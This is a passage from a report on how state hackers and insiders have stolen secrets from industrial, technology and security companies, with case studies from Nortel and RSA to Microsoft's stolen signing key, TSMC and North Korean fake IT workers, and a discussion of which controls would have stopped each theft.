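Telecoms operators have fared worse. A Chinese group called Salt Typhoon broke into phone and internet companies in many countries, seeking customers' communications rather than the companies' technology. Lin (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, cites a Canadian bulletin from June 2025 about one of these intrusions. The hackers had entered a telecoms company's network devices that February through a flaw that the maker had disclosed in October 2023 and the company had left unfixed for about sixteen months.

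Detailed chip cases may be scarce only because thefts come to light late. The public learned about Nortel three years after the intrusion ended and about NXP nearly four years after. With the same delay, a theft that ended this year would become known in 2029 or 2030. Attacks have also continued. China-linked groups were behind more than 58 percent of the state-sponsored intrusions against technology firms that the security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported.

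### What the thefts have in common

| | Way in | Time inside | Who raised the alarm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nortel | Seven executives' passwords | About 9 years | An employee | Lost |
| 2014 indictment | Phishing emails | Up to 2 years or more | Mostly undisclosed | Lost at four, unknown at two |
| NXP | Passwords leaked from other companies | 27 months | Investigators at another victim | Lost, amount unclear |
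| Cloud Hopper | Phishing, then providers' administrator accounts | Up to 3 years | Often outside investigators | Lost at some, unknown at most |

The hackers relied mainly on stolen credentials in all of these cases except possibly the one in the indictment, where they still took a whole company's passwords. Recent evidence is similar. In the cloud intrusions studied by Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026), which involved criminals as well as spies, every attacker who got past the edge of the victim's systems used valid accounts.

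Credentials are useful partly because many corporate networks are flat, meaning that a machine or account in one part can reach most of the others. At Nortel, hackers could read almost anything with seven accounts. NXP kept its designs on protected servers, but the hackers had two years to work toward them. SC Magazine's *Hackers hijacked cloud accounts of high-tech and aviation firms* reports that victims studied by Fox-IT and NCC Group also left instructions for remote access, and sometimes passwords, where an intruder could read them.

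Long dwell times also weaken other defenses, such as limits on outgoing data. If NXP had limited outgoing data from its design servers to one gigabyte a day, the hackers could still have taken about 800 gigabytes over 27 months. Such a limit protects a secret only if someone notices the intruder before all of it has been taken, which for a small secret like Westinghouse's pipe designs could mean within a day or two.

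NXP and much of Cloud Hopper fit the common claim that victims learn of intrusions from outsiders. Nortel is the exception because its own employee spotted the theft, but the company still failed to stop it.

### Were zero-days the decisive tool?

None of the four cases has a publicly known zero-day at its center. APT10 did write some of its own malware, and The Register's *China-based hacking crew pokes holes in UK firms and drains data* (2017) took its move to custom and open-source tools as a sign of growing sophistication. But custom malware doesn't require a zero-day, since it can arrive in an ordinary phishing email. The telecoms intrusions are the most striking example. In August 2025, the United States and its partners issued a joint advisory reporting that the hackers were having considerable success with publicly known flaws and that investigators had not seen them use a zero-day.

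These four cases are limited evidence that state hackers rarely need zero-days. The public record misses many of the most careful thefts, which are the most likely to involve zero-days. Even at Nortel, nobody knows how the hackers got the passwords. If zero-days were decisive in half of all such thefts, the chance of seeing none in four cases would be about 6 percent, which is low but not negligible. Zero-days have also mattered elsewhere, for example in Operation Aurora, the 2009 attack on Google and other companies.

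These hackers probably didn't need zero-days. A zero-day is expensive, and using one risks losing it, because a victim who notices the attack can report the flaw to the maker. A hacker who can get in with an old LinkedIn password has no reason to take that risk. Better password security would probably have stopped these operations as they were carried out, but a state that badly wanted NXP's designs could then have tried a more expensive method.

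## Did leading technology and security companies do better?

State attackers have broken into some of the best technology and security companies, which are the closest comparison for AI labs. They should be harder to enter than industrial companies, because they employ skilled defenders and their customers expect them to be careful. The early intrusions did take more resources than those against industrial companies such as NXP, where the hackers could start with an old password.

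### Google and RSA

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack from China on its corporate network and found that the hackers had stolen intellectual property, according to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010). Google also found that the same hackers had targeted at least twenty other large companies. Security researchers named the campaign Operation Aurora.

The hackers used a zero-day in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser, so an employee only had to open a malicious web page to let them in. They then went after source code. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, describes the group's aims in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), partly from a briefing by Google. The group wanted to find the code that handles logins, the engineers who worked on it, and the places where companies keep the keys used to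 make login cookies. Someone with such a key can forge a cookie and read a person's email without knowing the password.

Google lost some secrets but never said which ones. It also didn't say when the hackers got in, so outsiders can't tell how quickly it detected them.

RSA's loss in March 2011 is easier to follow. RSA was the security division of EMC, a data-storage company, and its SecurID tokens displayed a login code that changed every minute. Each token calculated the code from the time and a secret number called a seed, and the customer's server did the same calculation with the same seed. Because the method was public, the tokens' security depended on keeping the seeds secret.

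The hackers sent two phishing emails to low-level employees over two days, according to IT Pro's *RSA hackers exploit Adobe flaw*. Only four people received them, and the mail system put the messages in the junk folder, but one person opened one, according to an RSA executive in eWeek's *RSA executive reveals more SecurID breach details*. The attached spreadsheet, titled "2011 Recruitment plan", contained a zero-day exploit for Adobe Flash. F-Secure, a Finnish security company, analyzed the email and found it very simple apart from the zero-day. The infection gave the hackers access to every network drive the employee could use. From there they gained further privileges, reached the SecurID files and sent them to a rented server outside the company.

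RSA noticed the attack while it was under way. It had help from NetWitness, a security company it was negotiating to buy, according to a person close to RSA quoted in *'Tricked' RSA Worker Opened Backdoor to APT Attack*. RSA announced the theft on March 17, about two weeks after the phishing emails. Former employees told Wired in 2021 that they had found the stolen files on the rented server and tried to delete them, but the hackers had moved them seconds earlier.

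RSA first told customers that the theft did not allow a direct attack on the tokens. It offered to replace the tokens in June, after hackers used the stolen data to attack the defense company Lockheed Martin, which said it had stopped the attack. Darknet (2011), a security blog citing the news site Ars Technica, reported that the hackers had taken seeds, which left SecurID no stronger against them than an ordinary password. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said the company had withheld details to avoid teaching the hackers how to use what they had.

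### Kaspersky and FireEye

The next two victims were in the business of catching state hackers.

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, announced in June 2015 that spies had been in its network for months. It found them when it tested on its own machines a new product for detecting advanced intruders. The company called the malware Duqu 2.0 because it resembled Duqu, a spying program discovered in 2011. The malware ran almost entirely in memory, so restarting a machine wiped it and left little for an investigator to find. Infected machines that stayed on could then reinfect the restarted one. The spies used up to three zero-days.

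The intruders were interested in Kaspersky's new technologies and its investigations of other spies. Kaspersky said they had reached nothing critical to its products. Because this is the company's own assessment, and the malware was designed to leave few traces, the outcome is best treated as unknown. Kaspersky believed a government was responsible but did not name one. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Israeli intelligence had broken into Kaspersky's network around the time of this intrusion.

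FireEye, the American security company that owned Mandiant in 2020, was one of the organizations that installed the corrupted SolarWinds update. Its employees logged in remotely with a password and a second check on a registered phone. An intruder who had an employee's password registered another phone to that employee's account. FireEye's security staff noticed the new phone and called the employee, who said it wasn't his. They eventually traced the intrusion to the SolarWinds software.

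By then the intruders had taken FireEye's red-team tools, the programs it used to imitate hackers when testing customers' defenses. FireEye said the tools contained no zero-days, and it published hundreds of ways to detect them, which made them less useful to the intruders. The corrupted updates began going out in March 2020 and FireEye disclosed the theft that December, so the intruders had been inside for at most about eight months.

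FireEye's discovery exposed the SolarWinds campaign, which the other victims had missed. The campaign might have gone on much longer if FireEye's staff had ignored one odd phone registration. Microsoft then searched its own network and found the same hackers. In a few cases they had downloaded source code for components of its products, according to a Microsoft statement quoted by The Stack, a technology news site.

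### Microsoft's stolen signing key

Microsoft's loss of a signing key in 2023 is the most thoroughly documented public case of theft from a technology company. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service's identity system issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. An email service, for example, checks the signature and then opens the mailbox. Anyone with the key can therefore make a valid token for another person's account without that person's password or phone.

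In May and June 2023, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organizations and in more than 500 personal accounts. The victims included Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The Cyber Safety Review Board traced this to a chain of errors, none of which would have been enough by itself:

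1. **The key was too old.** Microsoft created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft's system for business accounts replaced its keys automatically, but staff replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand. In 2021 a manual replacement contributed to a major outage, and Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no alarm to warn staff that a key was out of date.
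2. **The key worked on the wrong accounts.** It should have opened only consumer accounts. Microsoft had published a single list of active keys for both consumer and business accounts, but it had not properly updated the software that was supposed to tell them apart. As a result, business mailboxes accepted passes signed with the consumer key.
3. **Nobody checked who had issued the passes.** The email system accepted passes that Microsoft's identity system had never issued. The Board thought that a check for forged passes would probably have let Microsoft stop or detect the intrusion by itself.
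4. **Microsoft let a hacked laptop into its network.** In April 2020 it completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a telecoms software company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already hacked the computer of one of Affirmed's engineers. It gave the engineer a corporate login, and the hackers used that access from April to August 2021 to look for documents about its identity systems.

Together, the first three errors let the hackers open almost any business or government mailbox in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft suspects the fourth led to the theft of the key but has no direct evidence.

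A Microsoft customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion. On June 15, 2023, its security staff noticed odd activity in the department's email system. The next day, they received several alerts from a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi," which compared the programs opening each mailbox with the usual pattern. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been innocent, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft.

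The rule depended on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium license, which the Commerce Department didn't have. The department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft a week after the State Department had noticed it, and it couldn't check earlier activity in its accounts because Microsoft had never collected those records. Few customers who had the log analyzed it in detail.

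Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or hacked users' devices. It took ten days to realize that someone else was using its key. It then drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer capable of breaking the encryption. Nine months later it still had not established how or when the hackers got the key, because it didn't have the logs.

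Microsoft took six months to correct its public explanation of how the key leaked. In September 2023 it wrote that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the system fails. It said the dump had ended up on the corporate network, where the hackers could reach it through the engineer's account. Microsoft soon realized that it had never found a crash dump containing the key, and told the Board so in November. It corrected the public statement only in March 2024, after the Board had asked repeatedly. Until then, customers had reason to believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the problem.

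The hackers' own choices limited the number of victims more than Microsoft's defenses did. The key could have opened other Microsoft applications, and Microsoft believed the hackers had kept their target list short to avoid notice. After Microsoft canceled the key, the group immediately turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred." Its best evidence is a comparison with Microsoft's competitors. Google rebuilt its identity system after Operation Aurora. In Amazon's cloud, each request carries a signature that authorizes only that action, and Oracle's cloud gives each customer a separate pair of keys. The Board listed eight such practices and found that each was already used by at least one major provider.

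This comparison shows that better protection was feasible, but not that the competitors would have kept Storm-0558 out, because the Board relied on what the companies told it and did not test their systems. Replacing keys frequently would have made a key stolen in 2021 useless by 2023, but a hacker who can steal one key unnoticed may be able to steal the next. Microsoft's main problem was that it couldn't tell whether hackers could still steal keys the same way.

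### Microsoft again, then F5

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed a second intrusion, by a group it calls Midnight Blizzard. The United States says the group belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which it also blames for the SolarWinds hack.

The hackers began attacking Microsoft in late November 2023 with password spraying, or trying a few common passwords on many accounts. One password worked on an old test account that had no second login check. Through that account they took control of an old test application that still had broad access to Microsoft's corporate network, and they used it to read the email of senior executives and security staff. Microsoft noticed on January 12, about seven weeks after the attack began.

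The intrusion continued after Microsoft detected it. The hackers used passwords and other secrets in the stolen emails to go further, and in March Microsoft announced that they had reached some of its source code repositories and internal systems. It also reported that the volume of some of the group's attacks, including password spraying, had risen as much as tenfold in February.

F5 took much longer to catch its intruder. It makes BIG-IP, a widely used product that directs traffic to an organization's servers and protects them. In its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that listed American companies must file after important events, F5 reported in October that it had learned on August 9 of a state hacker with long-term access to its systems. The hacker had taken parts of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 was still fixing. F5 knew of no critical flaws among them and no attacks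 that used them. It found no sign that anyone had altered its code, and outside security firms agreed. The Justice Department had allowed F5 to delay the announcement.

The remaining details come from anonymous people whom F5 had briefed, in a Bloomberg report carried by the insurance trade publication Claims Journal (2025). They said the hackers got in late in 2023 through F5's own software, which its staff had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet, against the advice F5 gives its customers. After securing their access, the hackers did almost nothing for more than a year, by which time even a company that keeps its logs for a year would have lost the records of the break-in.

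The hackers were in F5's network for about 20 months and reportedly used BRICKSTORM, a tool linked to China. F5's filing is good evidence that they worked for a state, but the evidence for which state is weaker. F5 named no country, and Bloomberg's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) relied on unnamed sources for the link to China, which China denied.

Stolen flaw reports are dangerous because they save a hacker the work of finding the flaws. F5 had been fixing its flaws in private, so it had to release the fixes before the thief could use the reports. The US government ordered federal agencies to update their F5 products within a week of the announcement.

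### Thefts of source code in 2026

Two companies disclosed similar incidents in November 2026, but no one has publicly tied either to a state. The magazine Der Spiegel reported that hackers stole employees' access tokens at SAP, the German business-software company, and used them to copy and change source code on GitHub, a website where programmers store code (Antoniuk, 2026, *Software giant SAP confirms cyber incident amid reports of source code breach*). SAP confirmed an incident but not the token theft or the changes to its code (Rojas, 2026, *SAP confirms security incident after reports hackers stole employee tokens*). The attackers are unknown (Jones, 2026, *SAP investigates suspected attack impacting source code*).

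1Password, which stores customers' passwords, lost internal source code and customer records through an employee's GitHub account. According to *1Password Breach Exposes Customer Data, Internal Source Code* (Kovacs, 2026), the hacker also inserted malicious code but did not reach the vaults that hold the passwords.

These cases show that stolen employee credentials still give intruders access to the source code of large software and security companies, and a state can use such credentials as easily as a criminal can. If criminals were responsible, though, the cases are not evidence of how companies fare against states.

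### Did skill help?

| Victim | Way in | Time inside | Who noticed | What the hackers took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Browser zero-day | Not disclosed | Google | Intellectual property |
| RSA, 2011 | Phishing with a zero-day | About two weeks at most | RSA | SecurID seeds |
| Kaspersky, 2015 | Zero-days | Months | Kaspersky | Unclear |
| FireEye, 2020 | SolarWinds update | Eight months at most | FireEye | Red-team tools |
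| Microsoft, 2023 | Unknown | At least six weeks in some mailboxes; key theft undated | A customer | Signing key, then emails |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Guessed password | About seven weeks before detection | Microsoft | Emails, then source code |
| F5, 2023–25 | Its own exposed software | About 20 months | Not disclosed | Source code and unfixed flaws |

The common reading of these cases is that skilled defenders catch intruders faster but can't keep them out. The claim about speed looks right for most of them. RSA caught its intruders within about two weeks, in a year when the median time to detection for Mandiant's clients was 416 days. Five of these seven victims found the intruder themselves, while only Nortel did among the four industrial cases.

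Still, seven cases is a small sample. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 52 percent of victims found the first evidence themselves. If technology companies did so at the same rate, there would be about a 13 percent chance that at least five of the six whose discoverer is known would have found it themselves. F5, a security company, took about five times as long to detect its intrusion as the 2025 median for espionage cases.

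It is harder to judge from this list whether leading companies were better at keeping hackers out, because it includes only companies that hackers got into. The cases do show that expertise did not make these companies impossible to enter. One state used several zero-days against Kaspersky, and another corrupted a supplier's software to reach FireEye and others. Neither attack depended on an obvious mistake by the victim.

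Microsoft and F5 made obvious mistakes. A large company can have excellent security engineers and still have a forgotten test account, a key that nobody replaced or a product that nobody updated. State hackers search for the weakest point, so a company's average skill may matter less than its most neglected system. The Board said Microsoft had given security too low a priority for a company whose technology more than a billion customers rely on.

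Faster detection helped most when the victim could make the stolen secret useless. RSA could replace tokens, Microsoft could cancel a key, and F5 could fix flaws. But a company cannot cancel a stolen copy of source code. At RSA, even detection within two weeks was too slow to prevent the theft. The companies on this list that limited the damage mostly did so after losing the secret. Some others have done better, such as Cloudflare, which limited the damage from a state intrusion in 2023.

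### Are these companies just attacked more often?

These companies may look bad only because states attack them so often. A company's yearly risk depends on both the number of serious attempts and the chance that each succeeds, and we can't separate the two using a list of thefts.

A company that stops a larger share of attempts can still be more likely to lose its secret if it faces many more of them. In an invented example, an industrial company faces one serious attempt every ten years and half of such attempts succeed, while a technology company faces five a year and 3 percent succeed. The industrial company's risk of losing its secret is 5 percent a year. The technology company's is about 14 percent, nearly three times as high, even though each attempt against it is about 17 times less likely to succeed.

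There is some evidence that states repeatedly target the same technology companies. Google investigators linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to both Operation Aurora and the RSA theft, and Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's network in 2021 before using the stolen key in 2023. Russia's foreign intelligence service reached Microsoft's source code in the SolarWinds campaign and again in 2024. But nobody publishes a count of serious attempts that failed, so the success rate is unknown.

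Thefts from technology companies may also be more visible. RSA, Microsoft and F5 had to warn customers whose own security was at stake, and since December 2023 American securities rules have required listed companies to report material intrusions. Nortel was under no such pressure when it found hackers in its network in 2004.

So the objection is probably right that these companies defend themselves better than their record suggests, but it explains some losses better than others. Few companies could have stopped the attacks on Kaspersky and FireEye, but a much less persistent attacker might have got in through the test account at Microsoft or the exposed software at F5.

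The objection is also little comfort to the owner of a secret that many states want. If a company faces five serious attempts a year for five years, and each has a 3 percent chance of succeeding, it has a 53 percent chance of losing its secret. To get that chance below 10 percent, it would have to stop all but about one attempt in 240.

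## How often did the secret leave with an employee?

A company can stop every attack on its network and still lose its secret to an employee. Insiders already have a login, so there is no break-in to detect, and they often don't need to steal a password or reach a second machine. Limits on outgoing data don't help much either, because an insider can photograph a screen, copy files to a USB drive, or remember how a process works and explain it to the next employer.

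States get access to insiders in four main ways. An intelligence officer can recruit a current employee, as Xu Yanjun of China's Ministry of State Security tried to do at GE Aviation. A state-backed competitor can hire people who bring the secret with them. A government can threaten an employee's relatives in their home country, or send its own people to apply for jobs under false names.

Coercion through relatives is the hardest of these to document. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a campaign in which Chinese government agents flew a man's elderly father to the United States to press him to return to China. The target was a former official, not an engineer with secrets, so the case shows only that China uses the method. Public cases of corporate theft under such pressure are hard to find, but an employee who gave in to a threat against their parents would have strong reasons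 to hide it.

### Hacking or insiders?

The CSIS survey of Chinese espionage in the United States found hacking in 46 percent of cases. Insider theft must account for less than the remaining 54 percent, because those cases also include outsiders who tried to buy restricted technology and spies who recruited government officials.

Hacking accounts for a larger share of victims than of cases, because a hacking unit can use the same tools against a hundred companies, while an engineer usually knows the secrets of one or two. If the 46 percent applies to all 224 cases on the list, counting each of Unit 61398's 115 American victims separately raises hacking's share to about 64 percent.

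Insiders probably account for a large minority of known thefts, but a company can't tell from this which danger is greater for its own secret. The best evidence on that comes from court cases, which show how the secret got out.

### American Superconductor

American Superconductor (AMSC), a Massachusetts company, supplied turbine control software to Sinovel, China's largest wind turbine manufacturer. Sinovel recruited Dejan Karabasevic, a Serbian engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. In March 2011 he downloaded the source code from a company computer in Wisconsin, and Sinovel used it to run turbines without AMSC.

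AMSC found out a few months later. Its engineers were testing a turbine in China when the blades kept turning after the company's software should have stopped them. The turbine was running a copied version of that software.

By then Sinovel had stopped honoring its contracts. AMSC's revenue fell from more than $100 million in the first quarter of 2011 to $9 million in the second, according to WGBH (2018), a Boston public broadcaster. The US government said the company lost 700 jobs and more than $1 billion in shareholder equity, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2018). Losing such a large customer can hurt a supplier even without a theft, but the stolen code made it much easier for Sinovel to leave.

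An Austrian court jailed Karabasevic for a year. The United States charged him, Sinovel and two Sinovel employees in 2013, and in January 2018 a Wisconsin jury convicted Sinovel of conspiracy, trade-secret theft and wire fraud. The company had argued that nobody could show Karabasevic took the code without permission, and that AMSC had failed to protect it.

The judge found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million and fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the legal maximum, according to the Justice Department's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million in a settlement, about a tenth of AMSC's losses, seven years after the theft. The verdict did not establish that the Chinese government had ordered the theft.

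### DuPont

US law has a more serious offense, economic espionage, for thefts meant to benefit a foreign government. In 2014, eighteen years after Congress passed the law, Walter Liew and Robert Maegerle became the first people a jury convicted of economic espionage.

The secret was DuPont's method of making titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, plastics and paper. The process also produces titanium tetrachloride, which has military and aerospace uses. Liew ran a consulting company in California and had never worked for DuPont. According to the Justice Department, trial evidence showed that he met Chinese officials in the 1990s and learned that they had made the technology a priority. He then hired people who knew the process, including Maegerle, a retired DuPont engineer.

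In 2009 Pangang Group, which the Chinese government controls, gave Liew's company a $17 million contract for a factory able to make 100,000 metric tons a year. Prosecutors alleged that the finished factory was based on a manual stamped "confidential" that DuPont had used to build its newest plant in Taiwan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man sentenced to 15 years for corporate spying on DuPont* (2014). DuPont learned of the theft from an anonymous letter in 2010.

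Liew, one of the sellers who went to prison, was sentenced to 15 years. Prosecutors had asked for at least 17 and a half, and his lawyers for no more than eight. Pangang, the buyer, had a working factory. The United States also charged the company and one of its managers, but by 2014 the case against the company had stalled over whether prosecutors had properly served notice on it (Taipei Times, 2014).

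### Micron

Micron is the largest American maker of memory chips. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company, wanted to make memory chips too and agreed to develop the technology with UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. Stephen Chen, who had run Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, moved to UMC and recruited many of his former staff. He later became president of Fujian Jinhua.

Two of the recruits brought Micron's secrets with them, according to the Justice Department's summary of the 2018 indictment. One had downloaded more than 900 confidential files before leaving and kept them on USB drives or in personal cloud storage, where he could open them from his new job. Taiwanese police searched UMC's offices in 2017 after Micron complained.

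UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecute Fujian Jinhua. In 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Fujian Jinhua, concluding that prosecutors had not proved it misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post.

UMC's plea establishes that Micron lost the files, but prosecutors couldn't prove their case against the state-owned partner, Fujian Jinhua, even with UMC's help. The acquittal makes the case weak evidence of theft by a state, although Fujian Jinhua may still have gained something from the theft.

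### TSMC

In 2023, TSMC, which makes the world's most advanced chips, was preparing a new generation called 2-nanometer. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had moved to the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking equipment to TSMC. He wanted to help his new employer win orders for the 2-nanometer production lines.

From August 2023 he asked former colleagues to open internal documents on their work laptops and photographed the screens with his phone, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the relevant database, so he borrowed the login of a colleague who didn't know why he wanted it and photographed confidential material for about a year.

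TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated, and went to the authorities on July 8, 2025, nearly two years after the photography began. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that prosecutors later found TSMC secrets still in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage. The parent company, Tokyo Electron, had said it found no evidence that the 2-nanometer technology had reached third parties.

In April 2026 the court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, and two other TSMC engineers to three and two. It gave a suspended sentence to a Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee accused of destroying evidence. It also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), suspended on condition that it pay TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury the rest. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected Chen Li-ming's and Chen Wei-chieh's appeals in July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees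 receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

The beneficiary in this case was a supplier from a friendly country. The court found that Chen Li-ming was pursuing his own success at work, according to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026). Prosecutors accused Tokyo Electron of failing to prevent the theft but did not claim that it had used the technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan hits Japanese firm with indictment in TSMC data theft saga*. But a Chinese intelligence officer could have made the same requests of the same engineers, and TSMC would have had the same trouble noticing.

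In July 2026, prosecutors indicted four former TSMC employees for allegedly stealing chip technology to transfer it to China (Chen, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*). The case grew out of an investigation into an alleged spy network linked to the Chinese military (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). This suggests that counterintelligence officers, rather than TSMC's own monitoring, may have found the alleged theft first.

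### North Korean workers under false names

North Korea has placed hundreds of its own people in remote jobs at Western companies, using stolen or borrowed American identities. The employer mails a laptop to an American address, where a paid accomplice keeps it switched on among many others in a "laptop farm." The worker controls it from abroad, often from China or Russia.

The table shows four of the US prosecutions. Its figures come from the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*, the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* and *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*, and Greig (2026), *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*.

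| Accomplices | US employers deceived | Money raised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 309 | $17 million | 8.5 years in prison, 2025 |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | More than $5 million | 9 years and 7 years 8 months, 2026 |
| Oleksandr Didenko | 40 | Not given; he forfeited over $1.4 million | 5 years, 2026 |
| Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena | About 70 | More than $3 million | Indicted in October 2026 |

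These cases involve roughly 520 employers, although some may be counted more than once. In the three cases with totals, the money averages about $40,000 to $55,000 per employer. That is several months of a programmer's pay and far less than most companies' secrets are worth, which fits the usual view that North Korea mainly wants the wages.

Some of the workers also take secrets. Between January and April 2024, one of the North Koreans' overseas accomplices in the Wang case got into the files of a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Some of the stolen data was covered by American arms-export rules. The prosecution of the laptop farmers made the theft public.

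KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff in security, caught its impostor almost immediately. It had hired a software engineer for its internal AI team after four video interviews, a background check and calls to references. The background check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real American. *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) reports that the engineer's new laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. Security staff saw the alerts at 9:55 p.m. on July 15, 2024, asked the engineer about them, and isolated the laptop about 25 minutes later.

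KnowBe4 says it lost nothing, which would mean it kept its secrets. It was lucky that the impostor set off a malware alarm, since one who had simply done the job for six months would not have. Its better defense was to give new employees very limited access, and none to the systems that run its products.

Amazon caught a North Korean who had been hired through a staffing agency as a system administrator and was supposedly working in Arizona. Its security software noticed that his keystrokes took more than 110 milliseconds to arrive, when those of a worker in the United States would normally take a few dozen. Amazon watched him for a few days, according to heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*. Its security chief, Stephen Schmidt, said that Amazon would have missed him if it hadn't been looking for North Koreans (quoted in Underhill (2025), *Amazon Detects North Korean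 IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues*).

Schmidt also said that Amazon had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024, and that AI and machine-learning jobs were increasingly a target, according to ITPro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800* (2025). Applications were growing by 27 percent a quarter, which would multiply them by 2.6 in a year. Only one hire is known, but that doesn't show how well the screening works, because nobody knows how many impostors passed without a telltale delay.

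That method of detection may also be becoming less effective. The FBI warned in October 2026 that North Koreans now pay Americans to appear on camera, do interviews and give fingerprints, Greig reports. The North Koreans also want identities that could get them US security clearances. A worker who can pass a clearance check would be much more useful for stealing secrets than for earning wages.

### Which controls would have worked?

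In most of these cases the company had nothing that prevented the theft, though it did have something that recorded it. The middle column of the table is a judgment about what would probably have stopped each theft, since no one can rerun the events to check.

| Case | Would probably have stopped it | Only recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| American Superconductor | Two-party approval to copy the full source code | Messages and download records used as evidence |
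| DuPont | Tighter control of the manual, though not of what engineers remembered | The "confidential" stamp |
| Micron | Blocking USB drives and personal cloud storage | A record of the 900 files |
| TSMC | Opening the documents only in rooms without phones; a second login check | Whatever irregularities TSMC noticed |
| Defense contractor | Checking identity in person before handing over a laptop | Records of when the intruder had access |
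| Amazon | The same check in person | Keystroke timing, which at least led to quick removal |

The TSMC case shows a weakness in two-party approval, which relies partly on dishonest employees having trouble finding each other. The TSMC engineers didn't have to find each other, because a former colleague approached them himself, and three of them took part. A foreign intelligence service could recruit several employees the same way, so two-party approval works best when employees can't predict who will have to approve a request.

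DuPont's problem was harder, because a company cannot delete or take back what a retired engineer learned over decades. The only technical remedy is to divide a process so that few people know all of it, which slows ordinary work and makes training more difficult.

### Should companies vet by nationality?

China was the alleged destination in most of the cases above, so some people conclude that companies should avoid hiring Chinese citizens for sensitive work. The main objection is that this unjustly punishes many honest people for where they were born. The company also loses good engineers, who may go to a competitor or back to China with what they know.

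The China Initiative, a US Justice Department program against economic espionage, became the main example in this debate. It included the Fujian Jinhua prosecution, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). Scientists and civil-rights groups said the program led investigators to suspect people of Chinese descent. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, in January 2022, and the department ended the program the next month. The official who ended it said he had found no bias in prosecutors' decisions but accepted that the program had created a harmful perception of bias.

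A ban on Chinese citizens would also have missed the insiders in all four main cases. Karabasevic was Serbian, Maegerle was American, and the engineers at Micron's subsidiary and TSMC were Taiwanese working in Taiwan. The North Koreans used American identities, so they would have passed a citizenship check.

Four cases are not many, and there are counterexamples, such as Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen convicted of stealing AI secrets from Google. Nationality is probably somewhat informative about risk, because a government has more ways to approach and pressure its own citizens, but it is unclear whether it is informative enough to rely on.

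Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, 2,000 of them from a country whose government wants the company's secrets. If one in 1,000 of that group would steal for a state, ten times the rate among the rest, the company should expect two thieves in the group and 0.8 among everyone else. Dismissing the whole group would lower the chance of employing at least one thief from 94 percent to 55 percent, but 1,998 honest people would lose their jobs. These rates are invented, and the real difference may well be less than tenfold, in which case the ban would reduce the risk by less.

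Controls on actions avoid the injustice because they apply to everyone. A rule that no one can copy the whole source code alone stops a Serbian engineer, a Chinese engineer and an American with gambling debts. It also works when an employee is coerced, since they can truthfully tell the people threatening their family that they cannot get the files.

The weakness of this reply is that action controls can't protect knowledge in people's heads, and someone has to administer the controls. A company may need to look into the backgrounds of the few people who have such knowledge or administer the controls. It can ask about conduct, such as an undisclosed second job, unexplained money or an offer from a state-backed competitor. Those questions would have been relevant to Karabasevic, whom Sinovel was courting, while his nationality was not.

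Blanket suspicion may also make coercion more likely to succeed. If a company already treats people from one country as likely spies, an employee from that country whose parents receive a threatening visit may not tell the security team, because reporting the threat could cost the employee their job.

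## Which firms are known to have kept their secrets?

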